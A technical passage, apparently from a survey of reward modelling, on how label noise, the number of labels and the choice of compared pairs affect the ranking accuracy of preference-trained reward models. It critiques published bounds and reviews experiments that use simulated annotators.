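The premise concerns how many labels a model matches, but training usually minimises cross-entropy. In the previous section's example of uniform flips, four answers A, B, M and C had true scores of 1.00, 0.90, 0.45 and 0. With 10% flips, cross-entropy training ranked B above A. If annotators also compare A with B directly, but only a fifth as often as each of the other three pairs, these comparisons are too rare to stop cross-entropy training from ranking B first. The learned order matches 82.0% of fresh labels, whereas the true order would match 83.2%.

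A model that maximised agreement would rank A first here, however rare the direct comparisons were. More generally, if annotators are right more than half the time on every pair, reversing a compared pair always lowers agreement with fresh labels. A model with the highest possible agreement therefore orders every compared pair correctly, even if annotators make many mistakes. This supports the aim of Sun and colleagues better than their bound does. However, agreement is hard to maximise directly because it stays constant as the scores change until two answers swap places, then jumps, so training uses a smooth loss instead.

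Sun and colleagues use order consistency to justify a different smooth objective, which trains a classifier to predict from one answer at a time whether it won its comparison. They point out that the probability of predicting both answers in a pair correctly is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities. They want to make this probability large, but raising an upper bound on it doesn't guarantee that it rises. A lower bound would help, and the probability is also at least the sum minus 1. If each prediction is right 90% of the time, both are right at least 80% of the time.

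The classifier's score for an answer is its log-odds of winning against a random opponent. One published bound is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, this score is at least the true score minus a constant. A lower bound on each score does not determine the order of the answers, but the win-total argument does, provided that all answers face opponents from the same pool.

### HUMOR's bound for large gaps

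Besides the rank-consistency proposition discussed earlier, Li and colleagues claim that label noise mainly affects close pairs, so the model preserves large differences in humour. In the main text, $\epsilon$ is the error rate of the annotation process. For pairs with a gap above some threshold, they claim that the probability of an order reversal is bounded by a function that falls as the threshold rises and grows with $\epsilon$. The main text doesn't give the function.

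The exact statement is in Appendix C.3, where $\epsilon$ is the average error of the learned model, not of the annotators. The two can be very different. With equal comparisons and unlimited labels, 30% uniform flips cause no reversals at all, while a model that fits badly can reverse pairs even if every label is right. Li and colleagues call the gap threshold $\delta$, but it is written $g$ here because $\delta$ was a probability in the other proposition. Their bound is

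$$\Pr[\text{reversal}] \;\le\; \Pr[d < g] + \epsilon_g$$

where $\epsilon_g$ is the share of pairs with gaps of at least $g$ that the model reverses. The proof treats every pair below the threshold as a possible reversal and adds the reversals above it.

The inequality is correct for any model, but it bounds reversals among all pairs, not among pairs with large gaps. It also gets weaker as the threshold rises, because more pairs fall below the threshold. If the model's average error $\epsilon$ is its share of reversed pairs, as the appendix seems to intend, then the left-hand side is $\epsilon$ itself, and the right-hand side can never be smaller.

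What would protect large gaps is a limit on $\epsilon_g$ itself. Li and colleagues claim that $\epsilon_g$ is at most $\epsilon$ and falls as $g$ rises. Neither follows from the average error. If the model reverses a share $\epsilon$ of all pairs, every one of those reversals might be above the threshold, so the average alone implies only

$$\epsilon_g \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{\Pr[d \ge g]}$$

This limit rises with the threshold because fewer pairs have a gap above it. Suppose a model reverses 5% of all pairs and true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then the share of pairs with a gap of at least $g$ is $(1-g)^2$.

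| Threshold $g$ | Pairs with gaps of at least $g$ | Most of these that the model could reverse | HUMOR's bound for all pairs, if $\epsilon_g$ is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 6% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 10% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 56% | 96% |

At a threshold of 0.5, a model that reverses one pair in twenty overall could reverse one in five of the pairs with large gaps. At thresholds above about 0.78, it could reverse all of them.

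The claim is right if reversals become rarer as gaps grow, but that is what the proposition was meant to prove. Under this assumption, pairs above any threshold have a reversal rate no higher than the average, so $\epsilon_g$ is at most 5% in every row of the table and never rises with the threshold.

### Accurate labels on a pair do not guarantee its order

Li and colleagues argue that $\epsilon_g$ falls because the Bayes error does. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible prediction of a label, and it falls as the gap grows because annotators agree more about easy pairs. But it measures how unpredictable the labels are. A model that orders every pair correctly still mispredicts labels at the Bayes error rate, and a model can reverse a pair even when the labels on it would be quite accurate.

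The example of uniform flips shows this if B's true score is 0.70 instead of 0.90 and everything else stays the same, so annotators still never compare A with B. Training gives B a score of 2.50 and A a score of 2.14, which reverses their order even though their true scores differ by 0.30. It correctly ranks B above M, whose true scores differ by only 0.25. Annotators would find the reversed pair easier, because 25% of their labels would be wrong if they compared A with B directly, compared with 28% for B and M.

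The model reverses one of the six possible pairs in this group, or 17%. It also reverses one of the five pairs with a gap of at least 0.3, or 20%. The reversal rate rises with the threshold, then falls to zero once the threshold passes 0.30. This contradicts both claims about $\epsilon_g$, even though the link is strictly increasing, the true scores lie between 0 and 1, and the comparisons connect the group.

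HUMOR's training pairs may have another kind of error, because Li and colleagues build many of them by spoiling a real meme and labelling the original as funnier. They describe these orderings as guaranteed to be correct. That is plausible in the easiest of the five tiers, but the hardest uses captions from their own model that are meant to be as funny as the originals. Some may be funnier, and those pairs would be mislabelled whatever the gap. Each training batch has an equal number of pairs from each tier, so if only the hardest tier is below the threshold, $\Pr[d < g]$ is already 20% on the training pairs.

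### Bounds that do protect large gaps

The claim in HUMOR's main text is true of a model that copies one label for each pair. Such a model reverses a pair with probability $1 - \xi(d)$, which falls as the gap widens and rises with the annotators' error rate. Whether human errors become rarer as the gap widens is an empirical question.

For a model that averages over labels, a bound can start from how far its agreement with fresh labels falls short of the annotators' average accuracy. Call this shortfall $R$. If annotators are right with probability $\xi(d)$ on every pair with gap $d$, each reversed pair lowers expected agreement from $\xi(d)$ to $1-\xi(d)$, a loss of $2\xi(d) - 1$. Reversals at gaps of at least $g$ each cost at least $2\xi(g) - 1$, so

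$$\Pr[\text{reversal and } d \ge g] \;\le\; \frac{R}{2\xi(g) - 1}$$

Suppose annotators are right 75% of the time on average and the model matches 73% of fresh labels, so that $R$ is 0.02. Then the pairs that annotators get right at least 60% of the time but the model reverses can make up at most 10% of all pairs. For pairs that annotators get right at least 90% of the time, the limit is 2.5% of all pairs.

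Unlike the bound in Sun and colleagues' proposition, this one does not require accurate annotators, and it is tighter for wide gaps. But it requires an estimate of the annotators' average accuracy, which developers cannot get from a single label per pair. The bound is also expressed as a share of all pairs, so if only a fifth of pairs have gaps where annotators are right at least 90% of the time, the 2.5% could amount to one in eight of those pairs.

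A proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) contains a stricter guarantee for answers ranked from a random set of preferences. With high probability, the top-scoring answer in every subset has a true reward within a fixed tolerance of the best in that subset. For subsets of two, this means the ranking reverses no pair of answers whose true rewards differ by more than the tolerance.

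## How many labels it takes to order a pair correctly

With a limited number of labels, chance alone can reverse a pair, even if most annotators would prefer the better answer. In the simplest case, $k$ annotators independently label a single pair, and the majority decides which answer ranks higher. Training a separate, unconstrained score for each answer gives the same order, because the answer with more wins gets the higher score.

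### One pair and a majority vote

Suppose each label is correct with probability $q > \tfrac12$. The majority fails if at most half the labels are correct, counting a tie as a failure. In that case, the share of correct labels is at least $t = q - \tfrac12$ below $q$.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this happens. Let $X$ be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of the total shortfall gives, for any $\lambda > 0$,

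$$\Pr[\text{majority fails}] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda k t}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda(q - X)}\bigr]\Bigr)^{k}$$

The expectation is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for any variable that stays between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most $e^{-\lambda k t + k\lambda^2/8}$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 4t$:

$$\Pr[\text{majority fails}] \;\le\; e^{-2k\left(q - \frac12\right)^2}$$

To keep the chance of a reversal at or below 5%, it is enough to have

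$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 20}{2\left(q - \frac12\right)^2}$$

The table gives the number of labels needed when annotators follow the logistic link with sharpness 1. The last two columns give the smallest odd number of labels that keeps the chance of ordering the pair wrongly to at most 5%, calculated from exact binomial probabilities.

| Gap | Hoeffding, no flips | Hoeffding, 20% flips | Exact, no flips | Exact, 20% flips |
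|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 604 | 1,676 | 271 | 755 |
| 1 | 29 | 78 | 11 | 35 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 1 | 9 |

For small gaps, $q - \tfrac12$ is about a quarter of the gap $d$, so Hoeffding's bound gives roughly $24/d^2$ labels, a number that quadruples when the gap is halved.

Uniform flips at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply the margin $q - \tfrac12$ by $1-2\varepsilon$. The margin enters the formula squared, so flips multiply the number of labels by

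$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

This factor is 1.6 when 10% of labels are flipped, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. The corrected loss from the earlier section doesn't reduce the factor. That loss enlarges the fitted gap between the two answers, but the answer favored in more labels still ranks first.

In exact counts, flips increase the number of labels needed on wide gaps by more than the factor suggests. At a gap of 3, a single clean label is wrong less than 5% of the time, but with 20% flips it takes nine labels to reach the same reliability. Hoeffding's inequality assumes every label is as variable as a coin toss. Clean labels on an easy pair vary much less than that, so flips add variation as well as shrinking the margin.

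These numbers hold only if $q$ is above one half. If a length bias pushes $q$ below one half, as on the pair where annotators chose the better answer only 38% of the time, more labels make a reversal more likely. The labels must also be independent, so repeated labels from one annotator with a fixed bias don't count as separate labels.

Ordering a whole group this way takes many labels. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and keeping the chance of any reversal at 5% means allowing each pair only a 0.05/120 chance of being reversed. Hoeffding's formula then has $\ln 2{,}400$ in place of $\ln 20$, so each pair needs 2.6 times as many labels.

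### Indirect comparisons

Fitting scores to the whole group uses the labels better, because comparisons with other answers also carry information about a pair. Under the logistic link, $k$ labels on a pair provide information $k\,p(1-p)$ about its gap, where $p$ is the preference probability. If nothing else connects the two answers, the standard error of the fitted gap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k\,p(1-p)}}$$

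Along a chain of comparisons, the squared standard errors add up. If separate routes connect the same two answers, their information adds up instead, where information is one over the squared standard error. Electrical resistance follows the same rules in series and in parallel. With enough labels, the fitted gap varies around the true gap $d$ approximately as a normal curve, so

$$\Pr[\text{reversal}] \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)$$

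where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve.

Suppose answers A, B and C have true scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0, and each pair gets 100 labels. Using only the labels that compare A with B, the estimated gap of 0.2 between them has a standard error of 0.20, and there is a 16% chance of ranking B above A. Using only the labels that compare each of them with C, the standard error is 0.33 and the chance of a reversal is 27%. Using all 300 labels lowers these to 0.17 and 12%. Adding the 200 labels involving C improves the estimate as much as adding 38 direct comparisons of A and B would.

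Labels on other pairs help more as the group of answers grows. If sixteen answers have similar scores and annotators label all 120 pairs equally often, the full set of labels provides eight times as much information about each pair as that pair's own labels do. At a score gap of 0.2, about 34 labels per pair then reduce the chance of reversing a given pair to 5%, compared with 271 when using only that pair's own labels.

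Indirect evidence reduces the effect of chance, but this gain depends on the link function. When annotators followed a normal link or flipped some labels, chains of comparisons led to the wrong order even with unlimited labels.

### Which pairs to compare

A comparison graph has a point for each answer and a line between any two answers that annotators compare. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) worked out how the graph's shape affects accuracy for a family of links that includes the logistic and the normal. They assume the graph is connected and the true scores lie within a known range. Without a limit on the scores, the worst-case error is infinite, because extreme scores produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1 to estimate.

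For $n$ answers and $M$ labels in total, the sum of the squared errors in the scores is at least of order $n^2/M$ in the worst case, whichever pairs annotators compare. Comparing every pair achieves this order, as does comparing one central answer with each of the others. The error is larger, at least of order $n^3/M$, when the comparisons form a chain, a loop, or two fully compared halves connected by only one pair.

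The standard errors show why. The table divides 3,000 labels among sixteen answers whose true scores are all close together.

| Pairs compared | Labels on each | Answers to be ordered | Standard error | Chance of reversal at a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 25 | Any two | 0.14 | 8% |
| One central answer with each other answer | 200 | Any two of the others | 0.20 | 16% |
| A chain of 15 pairs | 200 | Neighbours | 0.14 | 8% |
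| A chain of 15 pairs | 200 | The two ends | 0.55 | 36% |

A chain of comparisons orders neighbouring answers as well as comparing every pair does, but errors accumulate along its length. When labels are limited, Shah and colleagues recommend expanders, which are graphs that compare each answer with only a few others but spread the connections so that no group of answers is nearly cut off from the rest. Expanders achieve the same order of error as comparing every pair, with far fewer distinct pairs.

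Shah and colleagues also analysed numerical ratings with normally distributed noise. Apart from a constant factor, the estimation error falls at the same rate with the number of judgements for ratings and comparisons, so which is better depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is.

A small average error can still leave one answer with a badly wrong score, and that answer may come out on top. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, therefore bound the largest error in any score. In their model, annotators follow the logistic link and compare randomly chosen pairs, and the range of true scores stays fixed as the group grows. The aim is to identify the best $K$ answers, in any order. The number of labels this takes is of order

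$$\frac{n\log n}{\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{e^{r_K} - e^{r_{K+1}}}{e^{r_1}}$$

where $r_1$ is the highest true score, $r_2$ the next, and so on. Cross-entropy training with a suitable penalty on squared scores succeeds with this many labels. So does a spectral method, which ranks answers by how often a random walk visits them when it tends to move from losers to winners. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

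$\Delta$ depends on the gap at the boundary and on how far the best answer is ahead of the $K$-th, but not on gaps among the answers below the boundary. For $K = 1$, $\Delta$ is 0.18 if the best answer leads the second by 0.2 and 0.095 if it leads by 0.1, so halving the lead requires about 3.6 times as many labels. Increasing the number of answers from 16 to 160 requires only 1.8 times as many labels per answer. The logarithm is unavoidable with random pairs, because with fewer comparisons some answer would probably never be compared. The theorem does not specify the constant, so it gives the growth rate but not the number of labels.

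### Wide gaps are easy to order and hard to measure

The information a label gives about the gap, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 for two equal answers but 0.045 at a gap of 3. One clean label orders a pair with a gap of 3 correctly 95% of the time, but estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 550 labels. At a gap of 6, the same estimate takes about 10,000 labels.

Sriraman and Block point out that the number of labels needed to fit a Bradley-Terry model can grow exponentially with the largest reward. They suggest judging a reward model by how often it misorders two typical answers, with ties counting half, instead of by the squared error in its scores. They prove that if this ordering error is small, choosing the best of a well-chosen number of samples is a near-optimal way to win comparisons against the original language model. But a small ordering error doesn't guarantee a high average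 true reward, since the few misordered pairs might differ greatly in true reward.

The best pairs to label depend on whether the goal is to estimate the reward gap between two answers or to order them correctly. Sun and colleagues conclude from their convergence theorem that annotators should compare answers with fairly similar rewards, because the gaps between them are easier to estimate. Their argument for comparing answers to different prompts instead favours pairs with wide gaps, which are easier to order.

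### Scores inferred from features

A reward model computes scores from features, so labels on one pair also help to order others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a scorer that is a weighted sum of $D$ fixed features. They assume that the true score has the same form, that annotators follow the logistic link, and that the features and weights are bounded. Let $h$ be the root-mean-square error in the fitted gaps over the compared pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

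$$h \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{D + \log(1/\delta)}{M}}$$

for some constant $C$. The number of answers doesn't appear, so it does not matter if each answer takes part in only one comparison. What matters is the number of labels per feature.

This error limits how many pairs can be reversed. A pair with a gap of at least $g$ is reversed only if its fitted gap is off by at least $g$, so such reversals make up at most $(h/g)^2$ of the compared pairs. As with a single pair, the number of labels required grows with $1/g^2$. If $p(1-p) = 0.2$ on a typical pair, $h^2$ is roughly $5D/M$. With 1,000 features and 50,000 labels, $h$ is about 0.32, and reversed pairs with gaps of at least 1 make up at most about 10% of the compared pairs.

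The top-scoring answer can be bad even when the error on compared pairs is small. If the labels barely cover some combination of features, the weights in that direction are poorly determined, and an answer there can score highest by chance. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of labels, there are cases in which always choosing the top-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average. Under a coverage assumption, lowering the scores of answers that the data cover poorly makes the loss shrink at the same rate as $h$.

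Developers sometimes ask annotators to rank several answers and then split the ranking into pairs. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, but the six labels aren't independent. Zhu and colleagues show that training on the pairs still converges at this rate. They also show that, with many rankings, fitting a model directly to the complete rankings gives more precise estimates.

Neural networks can learn scores that are not weighted sums, but the known guarantees are much weaker. The convergence theorem by Sun and colleagues covers a network that computes each score from an embedding of $D$ numbers. Besides the logistic link and training that comes close to the global minimum, it assumes the following:

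- The true score is a smooth function of the embedding. Its smoothness $\gamma$ is roughly the number of times one can differentiate it.
- Few comparisons have preference probabilities near 0 or 1.
- The network's depth, width and number of non-zero parameters grow with the data at specified rates, and no parameter exceeds 1 in size.

In the most favourable case, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem's bound on the error in a gap shrinks in proportion to

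$$M^{-\gamma/(2\gamma + D)}$$

If $\gamma$ is 2 and the embedding has 10 dimensions, halving the bound takes 128 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a weighted sum. With 20 dimensions it takes 4,096 times as many, and with 1,000 dimensions the factor has 152 digits. Embeddings from language models have many dimensions, so the theorem can't explain why reward models work with the amount of data developers have. They probably work because the true score depends on far fewer directions than the embedding has, or has a simpler form than smoothness alone implies.

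Sun and colleagues obtain a rate that depends only on $D$ because the reward model scores both answers with the same network. Treating the two embeddings as one input would put $2D$ in the exponent.

### When a model memorises wrong labels

These guarantees apply to scorers of limited size or complexity. A very flexible model trained on one label per pair can fit every label, including the wrong ones. A weighted sum of features can do this whenever the pairs' feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs, because some set of weights then matches any pattern of labels. As with free scores, scaling up those weights keeps lowering the loss, so the score differences grow without limit during training.

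A reward model can memorise wrong labels and still rank new answers correctly. Suppose 100 pairs all have a true gap of 1, and annotators label 73 correctly and 27 incorrectly. The better answer in every pair has one shared feature, and each pair also has a feature of its own. The score difference in favour of the better answer is $u + v_i$, where $u$ is the weight on the shared feature and $v_i$ is the weight on pair $i$'s own feature.

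Without the unique features, training would give $u = 1$, which is correct. With them, the loss has no minimum, but a very small penalty on squared weights selects a solution. As the penalty shrinks, the solution approaches the direction of the smallest weights that put every pair on the side of its label by a fixed margin. For a margin of 1, these weights minimise

$$u^2 + 73(1-u)^2 + 27(1+u)^2$$

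which gives $u = 46/101 = 0.46$. A new pair with the shared feature therefore comes out in the right order, even though the model still reverses the 27 mislabelled pairs.

In this example, $u$ is positive whenever correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the label counts for a single pair also apply to labels spread over many similar pairs. At a gap of 1, eleven such labels would give a 95% chance of ordering a new pair correctly. The model can still overestimate the gap, however. By the time it separates the training pairs by 10, it scores the better answer in a new pair 4.6 higher and predicts that 99% of annotators will prefer it, when only 73% do.

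Real features are rarely unique to one pair. If the model uses an unusual phrase to fit a wrong label, it also misscores other answers with that phrase. Sun and colleagues cite a related warning by Azar and colleagues that, in direct preference optimisation, the Bradley-Terry assumption can cause overfitting if the sampled preferences are deterministic.

Limiting the weights or stopping training early prevents the scores from growing indefinitely. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* trains its reward models on each comparison only once, which gives them less opportunity to memorise it.

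### How much reward a number of comparisons can buy

The same paper addresses how much true reward a developer can gain from $M$ comparisons, whatever the training method. It assumes a large set of possible answers whose true scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. Each answer is a candidate for a given prompt with probability $f$. The developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing their scores. The language model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting behaviour can then be at most $K$.

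The average gain over the starting model, in standard deviations of the true score, is at most

$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2fM)\}}$$

The part that depends on $M$ follows from counting. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2fM$ are candidates for the prompt, and the labels give no information about any other answers. The best of $N$ independent normal draws averages at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. This argument doesn't depend on how accurate the labels are, so the ceiling is the same for clean labels and for noisy labels that follow the logistic link.

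If a tenth of all answers suit each prompt and $K$ is large, the gain is at most 3.3 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 4.9 with a million. If $K$ is 5, the limit stops rising at 3.2, after about 740 comparisons.

A second part of the theorem shows that a suitable design can achieve a gain of at least

$$c\,\sqrt{\min\{K,\; \log(f\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

provided that $f\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4. The design takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair of them once. With clean labels, this reveals their complete order, and $c$ is a universal constant. With noisy labels, $c$ also depends on how noisy the labels are relative to the spread of true scores.

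For noisy labels, the proof ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win. Cross-entropy training would give the same order if each answer's score could be set independently. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to those shares gives the tolerance mentioned earlier, which limits how far apart in true score two answers can be if they are ranked in the wrong order. The tolerance shrinks to zero as the number of answers grows, but extremely slowly. If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the true scores, labeling every pair of 1,000 answers once takes 499,500 labels and gives a tolerance of about 35,000 standard deviations. Getting the tolerance below one standard deviation takes roughly $10^{35}$ answers.

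The ranking is much better than that. The earlier formula gives a standard error of about 0.2 for the gap between two of the top answers among those 1,000. The proof's figure is so large because the proof assumes that every comparison is as uninformative as one between the best and worst answers imaginable. Its guarantee for noisy labels therefore holds in the limit, but we can infer little from it about data sets of practical size.

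The assumption that scores are independent matters more than the assumption that they are normally distributed. The paper reports that the scores in its experiments are not normally distributed, with a longer tail of bad answers on all four prompts it examined. But independence rules out learning from features that answers share. If each answer appeared in only one comparison, as in most preference data, all the winners would look equally good. Choosing any of them would gain 0.56 standard deviations on average with clean labels, and the gain would not grow with $M$. The paper's experiments use separate pairs, yet the gain still grows with more comparisons. That growth must come from shared features, which the theorem leaves out.

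## Experiments with simulated annotators

With human labels, nobody knows for certain which ones are wrong. Researchers can avoid this by simulating the annotators. A program gives every answer a true score, a known rule turns the scores into labels, and a reward model learns from the labels alone. The researchers can then check the trained model against the true scores. Christiano and colleagues did this for robots and Atari games. For language models, the true scores usually come from a stronger reward model, called the gold reward model. The experiment defines its scores as true, even though people might disagree with them.

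In a simpler design, researchers take existing preference data, treat the original labels as correct and swap a known share of them. The original labels only approximate the truth, because some of them are wrong. If 25% are already wrong, swapping 20% of all labels at random raises the error rate to 35%. Researchers also don't know how much better one answer is than the other.

### Twelve thousand runs with a gold reward model

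Sun and colleagues carried out more than 12,000 training runs of the first kind. Six language models wrote the answers: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, and a version of each fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers. The prompts came from the harmlessness and helpfulness halves of HH-RLHF, each with about 42,000 prompts for training and 2,300 for testing. Each language model wrote ten answers to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt, and open-source gold reward models scored them.

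The simulated annotators followed the logistic link. Their sharpness $\beta$ took six values from 0.5 to 10, which gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. The reward models were small. Each computed a score from a Gemma 2B embedding, using either a three-layer neural network or LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The runs took about 6,000 processor-core hours in total, not counting the time to generate and embed the answers.

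The researchers evaluated each reward model by using it to select the best of the 500 answers to each test prompt. They then measured how much higher the selected answers' gold scores were than those of the language model's ordinary answers.

The experiments compared pairwise training, using the Bradley-Terry model and cross-entropy, with the paper's classifier, which takes one answer at a time as input. With 40,000 labels, pairwise training did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates the classifier did better, and its performance fell less as errors increased. With $\beta = 1$, the classifier also did better at every data size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

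Pairwise training did better only with the most accurate annotators. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the error rate of 28 to 30% at $\beta = 1$ implies rates of about 13% at $\beta = 3$, 8% at $\beta = 5$ and 4% at $\beta = 10$. Pairwise training would then have done better at only two of the six noise levels.

### A classifier that scores one answer at a time

The classifier approach splits each comparison into two separate examples, labelling the preferred answer "won" and the other "lost". Because it doesn't train on pairs, any standard classifier will work, including decision trees.

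Suppose three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators with $\beta = 1$ compare all three pairs equally often. The best answer wins 80.6% of its comparisons, the middle one 50% and the worst one 19.4%. The classifier's scores, which are log-odds of winning, are 1.42, 0 and −1.42. These scores rank the answers correctly, but adjacent scores are 1.42 apart instead of 1.

A classifier that ignores the opponent can go wrong when opponents differ in quality. Suppose a second prompt has answers with true scores of 12, 11 and 10. The answer scoring 10 usually loses, while the answer scoring 2 on the first prompt usually wins, so the classifier learns to score the 10 below the 2. This does no harm within a prompt if the features identify the prompt. If they show only quality, better answers lose more often than worse ones in the classifier's training data. Pairwise training avoids this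 problem because it compares each answer with its actual opponent.

At the start of training, when all scores are zero, the two methods are almost the same. Both pull the winner's score up and the loser's down with a strength of 0.5. They diverge as the scores grow. If both answers in a pair have a score of 1, pairwise training still pulls each with a strength of 0.5, because the difference between their scores is zero. The classifier pulls the winner up with a strength of only 0.27 and the loser down with a strength of 0.73. Very noisy labels keep the scores small, which should make the methods more alike.

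That helps explain why pairwise training loses its advantage as noise increases, but not why the classifier overtakes it. The simulated annotators follow the logistic link exactly, so with unlimited labels and a flexible enough scorer, pairwise training would recover the correct order at all six noise levels. The difference must therefore come from the limited number of labels or from how the models were trained. Sun and colleagues gave the pairwise and classifier networks the same settings in every run and did not tune them, noting that tuning would very likely improve the results. When a third of the labels were wrong, for example, pairwise training might have needed to stop earlier or penalize its weights more strongly. The experiment supports the classifier as a good default under noise, but it doesn't establish that pairwise training is inherently less robust.

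### Varied answers are easier to label

How often annotators err depends on their sharpness $\beta$ and on how much the answers vary in quality. In Sun and colleagues' example, where the true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, the share of correct labels depends only on the product $\beta\tau$. Doubling the spread of quality therefore helps as much as doubling the annotators' sharpness. The share of correct labels is 67.5% when $\beta^2\tau^2$ is 1 and 84.3% when it is 10.

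Those percentages are too low for the stated values because they leave out a factor of 2 that the paper's formula for the distribution includes. The difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of a single score, so $\beta$ times the difference has a variance of $2\beta^2\tau^2$. With the factor included, annotators with $\beta = 1$ label 72.5% of pairs correctly when the standard deviation is 1, so they mislabel 27.5% instead of 32.5%. When $\beta^2\tau^2$ is 10, about 88.3% of labels are correct. The correction doesn't change the conclusion that more varied answers are easier to label.

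### Comparing answers to different prompts

Comparing answers to different prompts widens the gaps between their scores. With the corrected percentages, 88.3% of labels are correct across prompts and 72.5% within prompts in the earlier case, where prompt averages have nine times the variance of scores within a prompt.

Sun and colleagues tested this by pairing answers at random across the whole data set. With 40,000 labels and $\beta = 1$, reward models trained on these pairs chose better answers than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. The result held for both data sets, all six language models and all three kinds of reward model.

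They then varied how different the two answers in each same-prompt pair were. One version paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, and another paired the best with the worst. With the middle pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. With the extreme pairs, cross-prompt comparisons helped much less but did no evident harm.

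Label accuracy can explain much of this pattern. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, annotators with $\beta = 1$ label about 56% of middle pairs, 73% of random pairs and 94% of extreme pairs correctly. When 44% of labels are wrong, 40,000 labels contain little evidence about the order.

The researchers add that random pairs had average gaps similar to those of the middle pairs, and conclude that a lack of variety is a common problem in practice. If the gold scores were normally distributed, though, random pairs would have gaps about 4.6 times as wide as the middle pairs, so either the scores were far from normal or the gaps were only loosely similar. The researchers also found that the advantage of comparing across prompts correlated strongly with the average gap in same-prompt pairs, and was largest where those gaps were narrow.

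More accurate labels can be less informative about how answers to the same prompt compare. Suppose every answer to an arithmetic question scores at least 10 points above every poem. Annotators would label comparisons between the two almost perfectly, but those labels would provide little information about which of two poems is better. In the normal example, if the scorer uses separate features for prompt quality and answer quality, a label on a pair from different prompts carries about a quarter less information about differences within a prompt than a label on a pair from the same prompt, even though it is more likely to be correct.

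The evaluation chose among answers to the same prompt, so training on comparisons across prompts must have helped the reward models rank answers within a prompt. This is probably because some features matter in both kinds of comparison. If clear writing raises an answer's score on any prompt, comparing a clear answer to one prompt with a muddled answer to another helps to estimate the weight of clarity. The classifier has another reason to benefit, because every answer is now compared with answers from the same pool.

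Li and colleagues chose the opposite design for HUMOR because they doubt that people can compare humour reliably across meme templates. The experiments by Sun and colleagues cannot settle this disagreement because they assume that annotators can compare answers reliably across prompts. The gold reward model scores the answers to all prompts on one common scale, and the simulated annotators distinguish answers equally well whether or not the prompts match.

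In the normal example, the standard deviation of differences across prompts is about 3.2 times that of differences within prompts, so annotators could be 3.2 times less sharp across prompts and still label just as accurately. However, if the scorer uses separate features for prompts and answers, each label would then carry only about a sixth as much information about differences within a prompt. Annotators might also prefer one topic or template to another regardless of the answer, which would be an error tied to a feature. Measuring how sharp or biased annotators are across prompts requires human annotators, who could, for instance, label the same mixed pairs repeatedly.

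### A third of 300,000 labels changed

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) used a larger, 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained whole language models as reward models instead of small networks on fixed embeddings. The training data had 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each prompt, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in total.

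In the clean version, the answer with the higher gold score always won. In the noisy version, simulated annotators followed the logistic link with $\beta = 1$, which changed 33.6% of the labels. If the score differences were normally distributed, that error rate would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.9, so many of the pairs had similar scores.

The researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The model chose the best of $N$ answers, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score over all values of $N$. The scaling theorem in the previous section suggests that the gain in gold score should grow with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the gains that such a curve explains.

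| Reward model | Clean labels | 33.6% changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.989 | 0.963 |

The same kind of curve fits both versions well. For the smaller model with noisy labels, a curve in $\log M$ fits slightly better ($R^2 = 0.954$), but the difference is not statistically significant. A third reward model, with 4 billion parameters, had only clean labels.

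The researchers fitted the height and steepness of each curve separately, so noise could halve every gain without lowering $R^2$. The fits show that reward models kept improving in the same pattern when a third of the labels were wrong. The paper suggests that the pattern takes more comparisons to become as clear with noisy labels as with clean ones. This agrees with the theory, because errors that follow the logistic link don't change the order that unlimited labels would give.

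### Random flips at 10%, 20% and 50%

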